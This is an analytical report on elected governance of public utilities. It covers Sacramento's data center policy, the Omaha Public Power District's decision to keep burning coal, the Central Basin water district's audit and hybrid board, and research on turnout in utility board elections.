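Sacramento's vote to close its plant was also unusual. Opponents of nuclear power had lost all 14 earlier ballot measures against it around the country, including Measure B, Sacramento's first vote on the plant. *Ranch Seco* (1989), a commentary in the journal Energy Economist, noted signs that Sacramento might be a special case. Most other plants belonged to private companies, which a local vote couldn't bind, and few had performed as badly as Sacramento's.

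### Data centers in 2026

SMUD's voters could close the Rancho Seco reactor because they owned it, but they have much less power over a customer's data center. Link Logistics, a real estate company owned by the investment firm Blackstone, has been talking to SMUD's staff since February 2026 about a possible 300 MW data center at Depot Park, its industrial site in southeast Sacramento. Running around the clock, the data center would use about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours a year, nearly as much as Rancho Seco used to generate. Link Logistics has not yet applied to build it.

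SMUD already serves 16 data centers, but this one and a second that has made inquiries would each be larger than any of them, according to CBS News' *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers as two major electricity inquiries*. SMUD says large customers have long had to pay the costs of serving them. In the autumn, its staff drafted principles for customers that need more than 50 MW, including a promise that these customers would "pay their own way."

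More than 100 protesters came when the board's policy committee took up the draft on November 11. The directors declined to move it forward, saying it didn't protect customers enough. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Sacramento utility leaders decry data centers, call for stronger protections* that one director, Rob Kerth, had looked at how other utilities dealt with data centers and called their conduct "shockingly irresponsible." Brandon Rose, a director for ten years, was used to an audience of four or five. He left the room for about 15 minutes when a member of the public began screaming.

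Residents wanted a moratorium, but several directors said they had little power to refuse. If a city or county approves a data center, SMUD has to supply it. The board's president, David Tamayo, called data centers "a threat to our security and our safety" and said he supported national regulation, but he was not willing to have SMUD break the law. Salt River Project's lawyer had given its directors much the same advice nine days earlier. The City of Sacramento would decide about Depot Park, and its mayor asked his staff in September to consider a policy on data centers.

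The directors do control the terms. SMUD's *Exhibit to Agenda Item 2* (2026), a staff presentation from June, sets out two ways to impose them. The board can adopt a policy on contracts at any meeting, or write the terms into its published rates, which it changes only every two years and will next vote on in the third quarter of 2027. The staff had hoped to have a contract policy approved by the end of 2026, but by early December news outlets had reported no further decision.

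## Omaha: an elected board, a coal plant and data center demand

In December 2025 the elected board of the Omaha Public Power District (OPPD) voted six to two to keep burning coal at a power station in North Omaha. The district had once planned to stop by 2023. Voters had been electing supporters of clean energy to the board since 2018. But demand for electricity was growing fast in a region that had recruited large data centers, and most of the directors decided they could not convert the plant yet.

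### A state with no investor-owned utilities

Nebraska is the only state where consumers own every electric utility, through public power districts, cities and cooperatives. The governor appoints a Power Review Board, whose main job is to approve new power stations and transmission lines, not rates.

OPPD dates from 1946 and supplies more than 340,000 customers in 13 southeastern counties, according to The Washington Times' *Omaha Public Power District*. Each of its eight directors represents one ward, called a subdivision, and serves a six-year term. Two or three seats come up for election every two years, on the same November ballot as the race for president or governor. A single election therefore cannot replace a majority of the board, and a voter who dislikes a decision may have to wait years to vote against the director responsible.

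### Seats with one candidate

Three seats were on the ballot in November 2024. The figures come from Ballotpedia's *City elections in Omaha, Nebraska (2024)*.

| Subdivision | Candidates | Winner | Winner's share | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Eric Williams | 97.5% | 26,557 |
| 7 | 1 | John Hudson | 100% | 41,890 |
| 8 | 2 | Michael Cavanaugh | 60.6% | 43,787 |

More people voted for Omaha's Subdivision 8 seat alone than in Salt River Project's entire record election of 2026, although Salt River Project has about three times as many customers. The shared ballot probably explains most of the difference. Only 15,818 people voted for the same Omaha seat in the May primary, which narrowed the field from three candidates to two.

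Some people who voted for president left the power board race blank. About 950,000 Nebraskans voted for president in 2024, or 48 for every 100 residents in the 2020 census. OPPD's territory has roughly 850,000 people. If its subdivisions are about equal in population and their residents voted at the statewide rate, about 51,000 people in each one voted for president. By this rough estimate, roll-off was about 15 percent in Subdivision 8 and 19 percent in Subdivision 7. These figures are plausible, since Imperial County's roll-off was 16 percent in its uncontested utility race and lower in the contested ones.

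The same calculation gives 48 percent for Subdivision 6, which is hard to believe because Hudson also ran unopposed and his race drew nearly as many votes as the contested one. Subdivision 6 probably had fewer voters to begin with.

Uncontested seats are a separate problem from low turnout. If every registered voter in Subdivision 6 had voted, Williams would still have won unless an improbable number had written in the same other name. The 662 people who wrote in a name could protest but had no organized alternative. Smaller Nebraska districts have the same problem. The Nebraska Secretary of State's *Public Power Districts, Sample Ballot* (2024) lists a single name for several seats, including one each at the Butler and Cedar-Knox districts.

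An election with one candidate doesn't show whether a director is popular or nobody has noticed him. Williams had won his seat in an earlier election, and he may have been unopposed this time because voters were satisfied with his work. But an unopposed candidate also doesn't have to explain what he would do about coal or data centers to an opponent who has read the budget.

### The clean energy victory of 2018

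Some of the district's elections have been closely contested. In 2018 Williams and Janece Mollhoff won seats after campaigning for clean energy. A third supporter, Amanda Bogner, led by 225 votes with a recount expected, and she went on to win. Energy News Network's *Nebraska clean energy advocates gain at least two allies on Omaha power board* had reported that her win could give clean energy supporters a clear majority.

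Campaigners noticed how much a few inexpensive races could achieve. John Crabtree, who worked for the Sierra Club's campaign against coal, called the 2018 result "a watershed moment" for Omaha and expected the same in 2020 at the Nebraska Public Power District, which serves much of the rest of the state. Energy News Network's *Cash pours into Nebraska Public Power District board of directors campaigns* (2020) reports that one candidate there raised and spent $50,000 in 2020, after raising $17,000 six years earlier and not spending it all.

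That is still a small sum for control of a utility. OPPD's operating plan for 2026 came to $2.98 billion.

### The coal plant

North Omaha Station has five generating units. Units 1, 2 and 3 run mainly on natural gas, and units 4 and 5 burn coal. OPPD had planned for more than a decade to end coal burning there, originally by 2023. In 2022 the board postponed the conversion until at least 2026. The Reader, an Omaha newspaper, attributes that delay largely to a regional backlog that kept replacement power from connecting to the grid.

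By the autumn of 2025 OPPD was about to miss the second date as well. It cited growing demand and stricter grid rules as reasons for another delay. Since 2019 its highest winter demand had grown by 473 MW and its highest summer demand by 544 MW. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the high-voltage grid across much of the Great Plains, was also raising the reserves it requires. Each utility must have more generating capacity than its customers use when demand is highest, in case a plant fails or the weather is worse than expected. If the required margin were 30 percent, for example, 473 MW of extra winter demand would require about 615 MW of extra capacity.

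Converting units 4 and 5 to gas would keep them available in the long run. But they would presumably be out of service during the work, and the plan also called for retiring units 1, 2 and 3. A utility short of reserves has good reason to finish the replacements first. A January blackout in Nebraska can kill people, and an elected board would get the blame.

### Where the demand came from

When OPPD announced the December vote, it cited "rapid load growth" and did not mention data centers. It said it had added 23,000 customers in five years and that demand had risen by about 500 MW, or nearly 22 kilowatts per new customer. A house running its air conditioning might use 5 kilowatts at the peak, so 23,000 new houses would account for about 115 MW, less than a quarter of the growth.

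Most of the rest must have come from large new customers or from existing ones that used more. Data centers are the most likely explanation. Google and Meta run very large ones in OPPD's territory, and the utility helped bring them there. In 2017 it adopted a special rate for very large users, shortly before Facebook (now Meta) chose the suburb of Papillion for a data center. Economic development is also one of the board's written directives, and at the December 2025 meeting the directors accepted a report that the utility was complying with it.

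The elected board had encouraged big customers to come, and years later their demand made it harder for the board to keep its promise on coal. Voters who cared about the plant would have needed to pay attention in 2017, when the issue was an industrial electricity rate.

On November 3, 2026, commissioners in Cass County, south of Omaha, limited future data centers to 15 MW, according to KIOS's *Local News for Wednesday, 11/4/26* (2026). As in Arizona and Sacramento, a local government could restrict construction, which a utility with a duty to serve probably could not do.

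The Nebraska Power Review Board wanted the utilities' 2026 forecast to cover the difficulty of supplying large new customers as quickly as those customers want. The Nebraska Power Association, which represents the utilities, had concerns about the scope of the request. The board's *Minutes* (2026) record that two of its members met the chief executives of OPPD and the state's two other largest utilities on April 7 to discuss it. The governor had appointed the two board members and the utilities' boards had hired the chief executives, so none of them had been elected to run a utility.

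### The attorney general's lawsuit

The board had scheduled a vote on the plant for October 2025 but postponed it after Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, sued OPPD that month. Hilgers argued that the plan to retire the coal units conflicted with the mission the legislature had given public power, and that the district should put affordable, reliable service ahead of environmental goals. He said public utilities should not pursue "self-imposed environmental goals by raising prices for Nebraska consumers."

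His argument has some force, because a public power district has only the powers and purposes that state law gives it. But a utility has to weigh many costs and risks when it decides which fuel to burn, and the legislature left that judgment to elected directors. If Hilgers is right, Omaha's voters can't choose to pay somewhat more for cleaner air, even when a majority want to. They would still elect the board, but it would have little say over one of the main issues in its elections.

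Voters across Nebraska elected Hilgers, while only people in OPPD's territory elect its directors, so the dispute is partly about which voters should decide. The legislature could settle it by rewriting the district's mission, or even the rules for choosing its board, and most of the people who elect the legislature don't buy their power from OPPD.

The suit was still pending when the board voted in December. It probably added to the pressure for delay, but OPPD's practical reasons for keeping the coal units did not depend on it.

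### The vote of December 18, 2025

The resolution lets the plant keep running three units on gas and two on coal. It sets no firm date for ending coal use. OPPD's leaders said the conversion could happen in 2028 if the schedule holds.

The board added conditions after publishing a draft for public comment in November. The staff must assume in the district's next long-range plan, the 2026 Integrated System Plan, that units 4 and 5 will switch to gas and units 1, 2 and 3 will retire. The board must act within 120 days of the plan's completion. OPPD must ask the Southwest Power Pool to begin a transmission study within 30 days of receiving the necessary connection agreements, and plan to buy capacity from small sources spread around the local grid. Javier Fernandez, the chief executive, called this schedule "the fastest, most responsible path forward."

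The public can check whether these conditions are met, which it couldn't do with a bare promise. But the most important step depends on agreements that OPPD doesn't control. Anthony Rodgers Wright, who advocates ending coal at the plant, said the utility couldn't claim to be in the driver's seat "when you're not even in the car."

Williams and Sara Howard voted against the resolution. Melissa Wright of the Omaha television station KMTV reported that Williams complained the utility had "essentially already missed the steps" needed to convert the plant by 2026. This was a fair criticism of OPPD's earlier conduct, but it also implies that OPPD would have missed the deadline even if the board had voted differently that night.

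State senator Terrell McKinney said OPPD kept describing the transition as on track until August or September. If he was right, either the managers found out very late that the project was in trouble, or they knew and told the public something else. Both possibilities are worrying, because the deadline was at most 16 months away. The directors may have known more than the public, but they had no good reason to keep a missed milestone from the people who elected them.

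At the same meeting the board adopted the 2026 budget, with an average rate increase of 6.3 percent. Residential rates rose 6 percent, adding about $7 a month to an average bill of $115. Commercial rates rose an average of 3.7 percent and industrial rates 8.9 percent. OPPD attributed the increase to the cost of fuel, purchased power, equipment and the new reserves. It said that savings of nearly $60 million in 2025 had avoided a further 4 percent increase. By the same ratio, the 6.3 percent increase would bring in about $95 million a year.

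The directors thus put the largest percentage increase on industrial customers, a class that presumably includes the data centers. One would expect this if large users are driving up costs. But it doesn't show that they pay all the costs they cause, because a class average can hide big differences between a data center and a meatpacking plant.

Rates rose even though OPPD kept the coal units, but they might have risen more if the units had closed. OPPD says its rates after the increase are 30 percent below the national average.

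### The people who live near the plant

North Omaha is the historic center of the city's Black community, and residents have long linked the plant to respiratory illness. McKinney told the board its decision was "environmental classism and racism." He accused directors of campaigning as "climate justice warriors" and then doing the opposite in office.

OPPD had commissioned a health study, which found that continued coal burning posed no significant risk by the Environmental Protection Agency's definition. Lindsay Huse, the county health director, disagreed. She wrote to the board that coal burning was clearly harming people's health and placed "an unacceptable burden on specific communities, most notably North Omaha." If the board kept the coal units, she wanted the utility to work with her department on air monitoring, publish the data and pay into a fund for health effects.

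Researchers from Brown, Harvard and Virginia Tech also criticized the study at a public forum the week before the vote. They were concerned that it left out known effects of coal pollution and research that found these effects decline when plants cut emissions or close. OPPD responded to concerns about pollution by pointing out that it had cut sulfur dioxide emissions by half since 2015, and that units 4 and 5 emitted less than half of what federal mercury and air toxics standards allow. However, those standards mainly cover toxic metals and acid gases, while much of the illness that researchers attribute to coal comes from fine particles.

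The directors weren't well placed to settle a dispute among epidemiologists, but they could have given less weight to a study their own utility had paid for, or asked the county to choose the researchers.

The way OPPD elects its board also works against the plant's neighbors. Pollution is worst for people nearby, while all the customers in 13 counties share the cost and risk of an early conversion. Even if everyone near the plant voted on this issue alone, they would elect one or perhaps two of the eight directors.

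### The election of November 2026

In May 2026 two liberal candidates for the board, Carol Blood and Mark Gudgel, advanced from the primary to the November ballot. Blood was a former state senator and the Democratic nominee for governor in 2022, and Gudgel was an education professor who had run for mayor of Omaha. Clean energy advocates had a chance to win a majority, according to *How clean energy advocates could take over a major Nebraska utility*, an article reposted on a Democratic discussion forum (RandySF, 2026).

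Neither candidate came from the power industry. Gudgel had taught high school for 18 years. On his campaign site, Mark Gudgel for OPPD District 2 (2025), he promised to keep energy costs down, protect local workers' jobs and "rapidly transition the city" to renewable energy. Most voters would like all of this, but a director voting on the coal plant may have to compromise on one of these goals to achieve another.

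A board majority that supports clean energy would not necessarily vote to close the coal units sooner. If Blood and Gudgel both won and agreed with Howard and Williams, that side would have at most four of eight votes. A tie would leave the existing policy in place, so they would need a fifth vote. The campaign group Lead Locally had also endorsed Sara Kohen, a lawyer and school administrator, for a third seat (*Climate champions for Nebraska’s public power!*, 2026).

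The morning after the election, KIOS, Omaha's public radio station, broadcast the results of the races for governor and US Senate in both Nebraska and Iowa, but not those for the power board. Liberal candidates generally did well in the area in the election. Democrat Denise Powell won Omaha's seat in Congress, and *Election 2026 by the numbers in Nebraska* (Wendling, 2026) reports that Democrats won the races for sheriff and county attorney in Douglas County, which includes Omaha. These results suggest that conditions favored Blood and Gudgel, but they don't show how either candidate did. They also point to a drawback of the shared ballot, since many voters come mainly to vote for or against a national party.

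The winners take office in January 2027, in time for the next decision on the plant. In early October OPPD was still preparing its long-range plan (Anderson, 2026, *OPPD weighs how to power growth as energy options face resistance*). If the staff finish the plan on December 31, 2026, the board will have until April 30, 2027, to act.

The board also needs a new chief executive, because Fernandez announced on October 28 that he was leaving (McLean, 2026, *OPPD president resigns from utility for 'wonderful opportunity'*). The choice of his successor may matter more than any single vote on coal, since that person will direct the staff who write the forecasts.

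### How much the elections decided

The 2018 election changed the board's membership and may have made the directors more serious about replacing coal, but the coal units were still not converted on time. Six of eight directors voted for the delay in 2025, presumably including some who would have preferred to stop burning coal. They were responding to demand that already existed and reserve rules they couldn't waive, and they had to rely largely on their staff's account of how long the alternatives would take.

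The developer in Imperial Valley backed a candidate, but large customers in Omaha did not need to do so to affect the result. Once OPPD connects a data center, the utility has to plan for the center's demand, whoever sits on the board.

The board had more options earlier. It could have made new large customers wait until replacement plants were running, or required them to pay for those plants in advance. It could also have asked for an independent review of the conversion schedule while there was still time to fix it. The December resolution requires quarterly progress reports to the board, but only after the directors have approved a solution. The same rule would not have given the directors reports during the planning stage of the previous attempt.

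## Central Basin: a failed water board gains appointed members

The Central Basin Municipal Water District sells water wholesale in southeast Los Angeles County. In 2015, state auditors found that its elected directors had hidden spending from the public, allowed contracts without competitive bidding, and caused the district to lose its insurance. California's legislature kept the elections but added three directors appointed by the district's wholesale customers. Like the old board, the new one has fought over its managers.

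### A water district without household customers

Voters created the district in 1952 to reduce overpumping of groundwater. It buys imported water from a larger wholesaler, the Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, and resells it to about 40 cities and water companies, which supply more than two million people. In 2015 voters in each of the district's five divisions elected one director to a four-year term, according to the California State Auditor's *Central Basin Municipal Water District* (2015).

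Residents have little reason to know that the district exists, because their water bills come from a city or a water company. The district charges landowners directly, but the charge appears on the county property tax bill. That charge raised $3.3 million in 2014–15, or about $1.65 per resident. The district's total revenue was $56 million, less than $30 per resident. If the directors wasted a tenth of it, each resident would lose about $3 a year, which gives residents little incentive to study the candidates.

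### The trust fund

In June 2010 the board met in closed session and approved a fund to pay for an environmental study of groundwater storage. State law lets a public board discuss lawsuits in private, and the directors cited that exception on their outside lawyers' advice. The auditor found no evidence that they could reasonably have expected a lawsuit.

The district moved $2.75 million into the fund. It left the first $2 million off its public lists of expenditures and recorded the other $750,000 as "legal services", so a resident who read every list couldn't have learned what the money was for.

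The directors didn't know much more. The outside lawyers chose the contractors, drafted the contracts and paid the bills, and none of the payments came to the board for approval. One director who had voted for the fund said he didn't know specifically how the lawyers spent it. About $2.3 million went to the engineering firm that wrote the study, and $270,000 went to communications consultants. In 2012 a new state law effectively denied the district authority over groundwater storage, which left the study with very little value.

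### Contracts and directors' benefits

The district's rules required competitive bids and a board vote for service contracts over $25,000. In July and August 2012 the general manager approved two contracts for public relations and similar work at $24,960 each. He then approved a report to the board's finance committee stating that he had entered into no contracts on his own authority that quarter.

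The auditor reviewed 20 contracts and found that the district had awarded 13 without competition, 11 of them without adequate justification. Staff could also award a small contract and later enlarge it by amendment. Over three years, 134 amendments nearly doubled the cost of 65 contracts, to almost $30 million. The board had to approve amendments that exceeded the amount it had originally authorized, but it received no regular report showing how much each contract had grown.

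In 2007, the district gave Pacifica Services, an engineering firm, a $600,000 contract without competition. After eight amendments, the district had paid the firm nearly $4.2 million. It then sued Pacifica for fraud and settled by paying it another $875,000. The general manager had failed to report 31 gifts from Pacifica on time, including rounds of golf, and a director who voted for its contracts had failed to report 28. The gifts were worth about $7,900 in total. The state's political ethics commission fined the manager $30,000 and the director $31,500.

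The directors also gave themselves generous pay and benefits. In 2014–15 the district spent about $257,000 on their meeting fees, health and life insurance, and car and phone allowances, or roughly $51,000 each for part-time work. Meeting fees at the median elected power board in Buttel's survey come to about a ninth of that. Each Central Basin director could also direct $5,000 of district money that year to "outreach", a limit later reduced to $3,000. Recipients over the years included golf tournaments, pageants and car shows. This outreach spending was fairly visible, but it probably helped incumbents, because recipients were more likely to remember which director sent the money than to question its connection to water.

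### Deficits and the loss of insurance

The district overestimated its revenue four years in a row, by as much as 32 percent, and ran deficits in three of them. Its lenders required net revenue of at least $1.15 for every dollar due on its debt, but in 2012–13 it had 20 cents. Outside auditors recommended a formal debt policy in 2011, 2012 and 2013, and the board never adopted one. The credit rating agency Moody's downgraded the debt twice. Voters couldn't tell any of this from their water bills, because the board hadn't raised its surcharge on imported water since 2011–12.

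The district had bought its insurance through a pool of California water agencies. In 2014 the pool became alarmed at the number of employment claims against the district, many of which stemmed from the directors' own actions. It offered to let the district apply to keep some coverage under several conditions, including that the board could fire a general manager only by a four-fifths vote. The directors scheduled a special meeting to discuss the offer, but too few came, and the pool voted to cancel the coverage.

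The district found private insurers, and its broker warned that changes in senior staff would affect the price. The next month the board voted three to two to fire its general manager. He filed a claim for $8.2 million, and the district's insurer for employment claims declined to renew. By 2015 the district was paying $199,096 a year in premiums, up from $70,420, for half as much general liability coverage.

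Staff had explained the danger to the directors several times in March and April, so better reporting wouldn't have saved the insurance.

### Why voters couldn't fix the board

Voters replaced two of the five directors in 2012, and one of the new directors was apparently the one who sued to recover the trust fund money. But many of the problems continued, and six people ran the district between 2010 and 2015. The auditor also noted that companies doing business with the district donated to directors' campaigns, where small donations can have a large effect.

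The auditor's main explanation was that the directors were accountable to the wrong people. The cities and water companies that bought the water knew the district well but had no vote. The auditor suggested that they appoint the whole board, as Metropolitan's member agencies do.

### Assembly Bill 1794

The legislature chose a hybrid board instead. Its statute appears in LegiScan's *Central Basin Municipal Water District* (2016). The three appointed directors would first join the existing five, for a temporary board of eight. After the November 2022 election, the elected seats would fall to four:

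| Seats | Who chooses | How votes count |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Voters, one seat per division | One per voter |
| 1 | The five largest buyers of the district's water | One per buyer |
| 1 | Cities that buy from the district | One per city |
| 1 | All the retailers | By number of service connections |

The statute requires appointees to have spent at least five years in a job with material responsibility for some part of a public water system, such as its engineering, finances or regulation. They must live or work in the district. They may not hold elected office, own more than 0.5 percent of a company regulated by the state utility commission, or serve two terms in a row. Appointees lose their seats if they stop working for the kind of employer the seat represents. The three appointees may not all represent large retailers, all represent cities or all represent small systems.

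Appointees receive meeting fees but no car or phone allowance. They must stay out of any decision that could directly and materially benefit them financially. Washington State, by contrast, barred the outside members of its nuclear board from any connection with the region's utilities.

A companion bill originally would have kept all five elected seats and added two appointed ones, according to the Assembly Committee on Local Government's *Central Basin Municipal Water District* (2016). CalMatters reports that county supervisors would have filled those two seats, so the experts wouldn't have owed their positions to the district's water customers. Governor Jerry Brown signed both bills in September 2016, but the version with customer-appointed members prevailed.

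### The fight over Alejandro Rojas

The district hired Alejandro Rojas as general manager in 2020. In August 2022 prosecutors charged him over his previous job as superintendent of the Bassett Unified School District, alleging a scheme to take more than $1.4 million from the schools. KFI AM 640's *Ex-Superintendent of Bassett USD Charged in Money Laundering Case* (2022) lists 12 counts of money laundering, three of perjury and one each of soliciting a bribe, embezzlement and conflict of interest. Rojas denied the allegations.

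Most of the detailed reporting on what followed comes from Brian Hews, publisher of a local newspaper that openly takes Rojas's side. In *Central Basin to Review Legal Counsel as 2024-2026 Fees Top $2 Million* (2026), he writes that the district's attorney warned directors in late 2023 against putting Rojas on leave. Rojas's contract and the district's code required six of seven votes. Four directors hired a new attorney, who advised that a simple majority was enough, and the four then put Rojas on leave.

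The six-vote rule probably comes from the insurance pool's condition, which the auditor had also recommended. Four-fifths of seven is 5.6, so a board of seven needs six votes. The rule was meant to stop a narrow majority from firing one manager after another, but it also let any two directors protect a manager facing felony charges.

On November 1, 2024, four directors fired Rojas at a special meeting while the other three were absent. Two of the four, Golden State Water manager Nem Ochoa and City of Industry engineer Joanna Moreno, were appointees, according to Hews (2025) in *Central Basin Board Wants to Settle With Former GM Alex Rojas*. The majority relied on an outside accounting firm's report that accused Rojas of financial misconduct at the water district. Hews says the firm later admitted that some of its figures "could be incorrect".

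Rojas sued for reinstatement. In March 2025 a judge ruled against the board on a procedural point, and by October the board was seeking a settlement, according to Hews. In summer 2025 prosecutors announced further bribery charges against Rojas, which Hews also connects to the school district. No court had convicted Rojas in the 2022 case by April 2026, when Hews described it as unresolved and before the judge. No outcome appears to have been reported for the 2025 charges.

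The board also fired the next permanent manager, Elaine Jeng, in February 2026. In October the district was advertising the job again, at $305,000 to $350,000 a year (PublicCEO's *General Manager* (2026)).

### Whether the hybrid board worked

The appointees didn't bring stability. Hews (2026), in *Another GM Ousted at Central Basin as Financial Questions Mount*, counts five general managers "in just a few years". Old contracting practices also continued. Hews (2026) reports in *Central Basin Rejects Fourth MV Cheng Contract Amendment* that a finance consultant's contract began at $21,125, below the old bidding threshold, and that amendments raised it to $611,125 before the board refused a fourth one in July 2026.

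The district's finances are harder to judge. Hews says cash grew from $7.4 million in 2020 to more than $17 million in 2023, then fell to about $9.5 million by May 2025. He credits Rojas with the rise and blames Rojas's opponents for the fall, but he acknowledges that the district sold a property before the peak, so some of the increase was a one-time gain. Lawsuits account for part of the later decline. *Central Basin Spent $465,000 on Rojas Litigation* (Hews, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the district had spent nearly $871,000 on outside legal costs for the Rojas case and one other.

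Some things improved after the audit. By mid-2016 the board was receiving quarterly progress reports and had seen a long-term financial model, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2015-102 All Recommendation Responses*. But those changes came before any appointee took a seat, and they seem to have resulted more from the audit and from the work of Kevin Hunt, an experienced manager whom the old elected board had hired.

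Engineers and water managers can tell directors whether a pipeline estimate is sensible, but their expertise does little about secrecy, favoritism and feuds, which were Central Basin's worst problems. The board has four elected and three appointed directors, so the appointees decide the outcome whenever the elected members split, and they were bound to be drawn into the feuds.

The statute itself is also flawed, because the general manager notifies the retailers of an opening, collects their nominations and counts their votes for directors who will oversee the manager. Hews reports that the terms of Ochoa and Moreno expired in November 2024 and that Jeng and the board majority twice blocked the process for replacing them. Ochoa and Moreno were still on the board in February 2026. If his account is right, they helped run the district for more than a year after their terms ended, and residents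 had no election in which to remove them.

### Directors whom the customers choose

A director who works for a water retailer votes on the price his employer pays. Hunt raised related objections in 2015. He pointed out that residents also pay the district through their property taxes, and that the public vote kept any one group of retailers from dominating. He feared that large or wealthy retailers would set policies that hurt small ones.

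The statute partly addresses his point by dividing the three seats among different kinds of retailer. The appointees still aren't neutral, and the retailers didn't expect them to be. CalMutuals, an association of small nonprofit water companies, welcomed the chance to choose someone who would "support small system priorities".

The conflict is less serious than it would be with an ordinary supplier's customers. Retailers and the households they serve both want cheap, reliable water, but their interests diverge over conservation, recycled water and who should pay for new pipes. Retailers could also notice waste more easily than residents, so giving them a minority of seats was reasonable. County supervisors might have chosen more independent experts, but would have had less reason to follow the district closely.

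### Pine Tree Power

A campaign in Maine proposed a hybrid board on a much larger scale. Pine Tree Power would have bought out the state's two big investor-owned electric utilities, Central Maine Power and Versant. Voters would have elected seven of its 13 directors, and those seven, rather than the utility's large customers, would have chosen the other six for their expertise.

Opponents argued that the plan would put politicians in charge of the grid and that candidates could win without knowing anything about electricity. Supporters replied that the board would hire a private operator to run the system, and that elected directors would answer to Mainers, whereas the existing companies answered to owners in Spain and Canada. Maine's utility commission would still have regulated the system, giving the directors a permanent outside check that Central Basin's directors lacked.

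In November 2023 about 70 percent of voters rejected the plan. The utilities' owners had spent roughly $40 million against it, far more than its supporters spent, and the purchase would have required billions of dollars in borrowing, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about the board. On the same ballot, voters approved by nearly two to one a measure requiring a public vote before a consumer-owned utility can borrow more than $1 billion.

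## What studies of many utilities find

The six utilities from Salt River Project to Central Basin are well documented mainly because something went wrong at them or people fought over them. A board that runs a water system well and without controversy for 40 years attracts no auditors and few reporters. Studies of hundreds of utilities mostly avoid this bias, but most of them compare public with private ownership, or one type of election with another. None of the studies below compares utilities with elected boards to similar utilities with appointed boards, so the best evidence on that question comes from officials in related jobs, such as city treasurers and state utility regulators.

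### How many people vote

Turnout depends heavily on the date of the election. Anzia's *Timing and Turnout* reports that the vast majority of the more than 500,000 elected officials in the United States win office on a day other than the national Election Day. When Sacramento County required its special districts to move from odd-year elections to even-year general elections, average turnout rose from 17 to 45 percent of registered voters, according to *Little Leviathans Everywhere* (2014), a Federalist opinion piece hostile to special districts. *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure* (Bodéré, Brancaccio and Kang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in California city council elections, where turnout averages 27 percent when they share a date with state or federal elections and 16 percent when they don't. Rising bills have made people more interested in utility boards, according to WBUR's *Rising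 electricity costs have led to surging interest in utility board elections* (2026), yet turnout in Salt River Project's record stand-alone election that April was only 6 to 11 percent.

A shared ballot also leads to roll-off, where people vote in other races but leave the utility race blank. If 45 percent of registered voters turn out and a fifth of them skip the utility race, 36 percent have voted for a director, still about twice as many as before. The extra voters may know less about the utility, but earlier research cited by Bodéré and colleagues found that they make the electorate more representative by age, race and party.

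No credible national turnout figure exists even for school boards, whose 80,000 members are the largest group of elected officials in the country. Shepardson, Lyon and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Capturing Voter Turnout at the School District Level*, and their reasons apply equally to utilities. Officials often report local results by county, but only 7 percent of school districts have the same boundaries as a county. The number of registered voters in each ward is rarely published, which makes turnout hard to calculate when each ward elects its own member. If voters fill several seats at once, the vote total also exceeds the number of people who voted.

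Their solution was to use each state's voter file, a list of registered voters with their addresses and the elections they voted in. They placed the addresses on a map of school districts and counted who had voted in each district, for 3,288 elections in North Carolina and Washington State between 2013 and 2022. Average turnout was 46 percent in North Carolina and 41 percent in Washington, far above the single digits or low teens that earlier studies often found. In North Carolina it was 50 percent among white voters and 28 percent among Hispanic voters. Voter files record who cast a ballot but not which contests they filled in, so these figures include people who skipped the school board race. The method should also work for utility districts, where it would replace the rough estimates that are all anyone can make for Omaha or Phoenix.

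Turnout also falls as a jurisdiction grows. *A Comparison of Costs in Privately-Owned and Publicly-Owned Electric Utilities* (Koh, Berg and Kenny, 1996) cites studies of school budget votes, city-county mergers and Israeli local elections in which turnout was 1 to 2 percent lower with a 10 percent increase in registered voters. On those estimates, if turnout is 20 percent in one district, it would be about 13 to 16 percent in a district with ten times as many registered voters.

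Members of electric cooperatives vote even less. More than 70 percent of cooperatives had turnout below 10 percent between 2006 and 2011, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016), which used data from the US Department of Agriculture. The institute favors local control of energy, so it had no obvious reason to understate turnout. Small, remote cooperatives often reached 20 to 30 percent, while those around big towns were often below 5 percent. One cooperative in Missouri regularly reported more than 90 percent, possibly because a committee of its board could vote on behalf of any member who had used a proxy ballot in the past but didn't return one for the current election.

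At Jackson Energy in Kentucky, no sitting director had faced an opponent in 71 years until Randy Wilson, a folk musician, ran in 2009. He lost 740 to 151. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies and handed them to members at the meeting, who could vote them as they chose. It banned proxies soon after the election, and in 2013 a newcomer beat an incumbent.

Easier voting raises turnout a little. Roanoke Electric Cooperative in North Carolina averaged 4 percent turnout in the institute's data and about 10 percent in 2021, after it introduced online voting, according to *Grassroots Democracies?*. But no incumbent had a challenger that year, so the additional voters had nothing to decide. Voters also had no choice in Omaha's uncontested seats, despite much higher turnout.

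### Does low turnout help organized groups?

People with a large stake in a local government vote whenever it holds an election. If 2,000 of a district's 100,000 registered voters are utility employees and their relatives, and all of them always vote, they cast 4 percent of the votes when turnout is 45 percent and 20 percent when turnout is 10 percent. City Journal's *When Is the Election* lists homeowners, developers, city employees and business owners among the people who still vote in a stand-alone city election.

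Most of the evidence comes from schools, where teachers' unions are the best-organized group. Districts with stand-alone elections pay experienced teachers over 3 percent more than districts that vote on general election days, according to a summary of Anzia's research in The Monkey Cage's *Special Interests and Off Year Elections* (2011). Anzia's *Election Timing and the Electoral Influence of Interest Groups* (2011) found that in Minnesota, when turnout is around 10 percent, a further drop of five points goes with average salaries about 0.7 percent higher, or $420 a year on a $60,000 salary. She also estimates, in The Journalist's Resource, that police officers and firefighters earn more in California cities with stand-alone elections.

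A strong union might get both higher pay and a convenient election date, so these comparisons don't prove that the date causes the higher pay. Changes in the law provide better tests. In 2006 Texas forced about a fifth of its school districts to move their elections to the national election day, and the trustees of those districts then gave teachers smaller raises. *The Timing of Elections* (Berry and Gersen, 2010) found weaker results in California, which let school boards move their elections in the 1980s. Turnout changed dramatically, but the changes in teachers' pay and pupils' test scores were modest and statistically fragile. Across local governments, election dates seem to make no substantial difference to total spending, the number of employees or their average pay. Low turnout probably helps organized employees, but the gain seems to be a few percent at most.

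A government with only one job may be easier for interest groups to control, whenever its elections are held. In *Imperfect Union*, Berry (2009) argues that Americans have so many local governments, each with its own elections, that few people follow any of them, and the groups that care about each one get their way. His model compares one government that does everything with several single-purpose governments covering the same territory. In the model, moving an issue from the general government to a special district increases the influence of the groups concerned with that issue.

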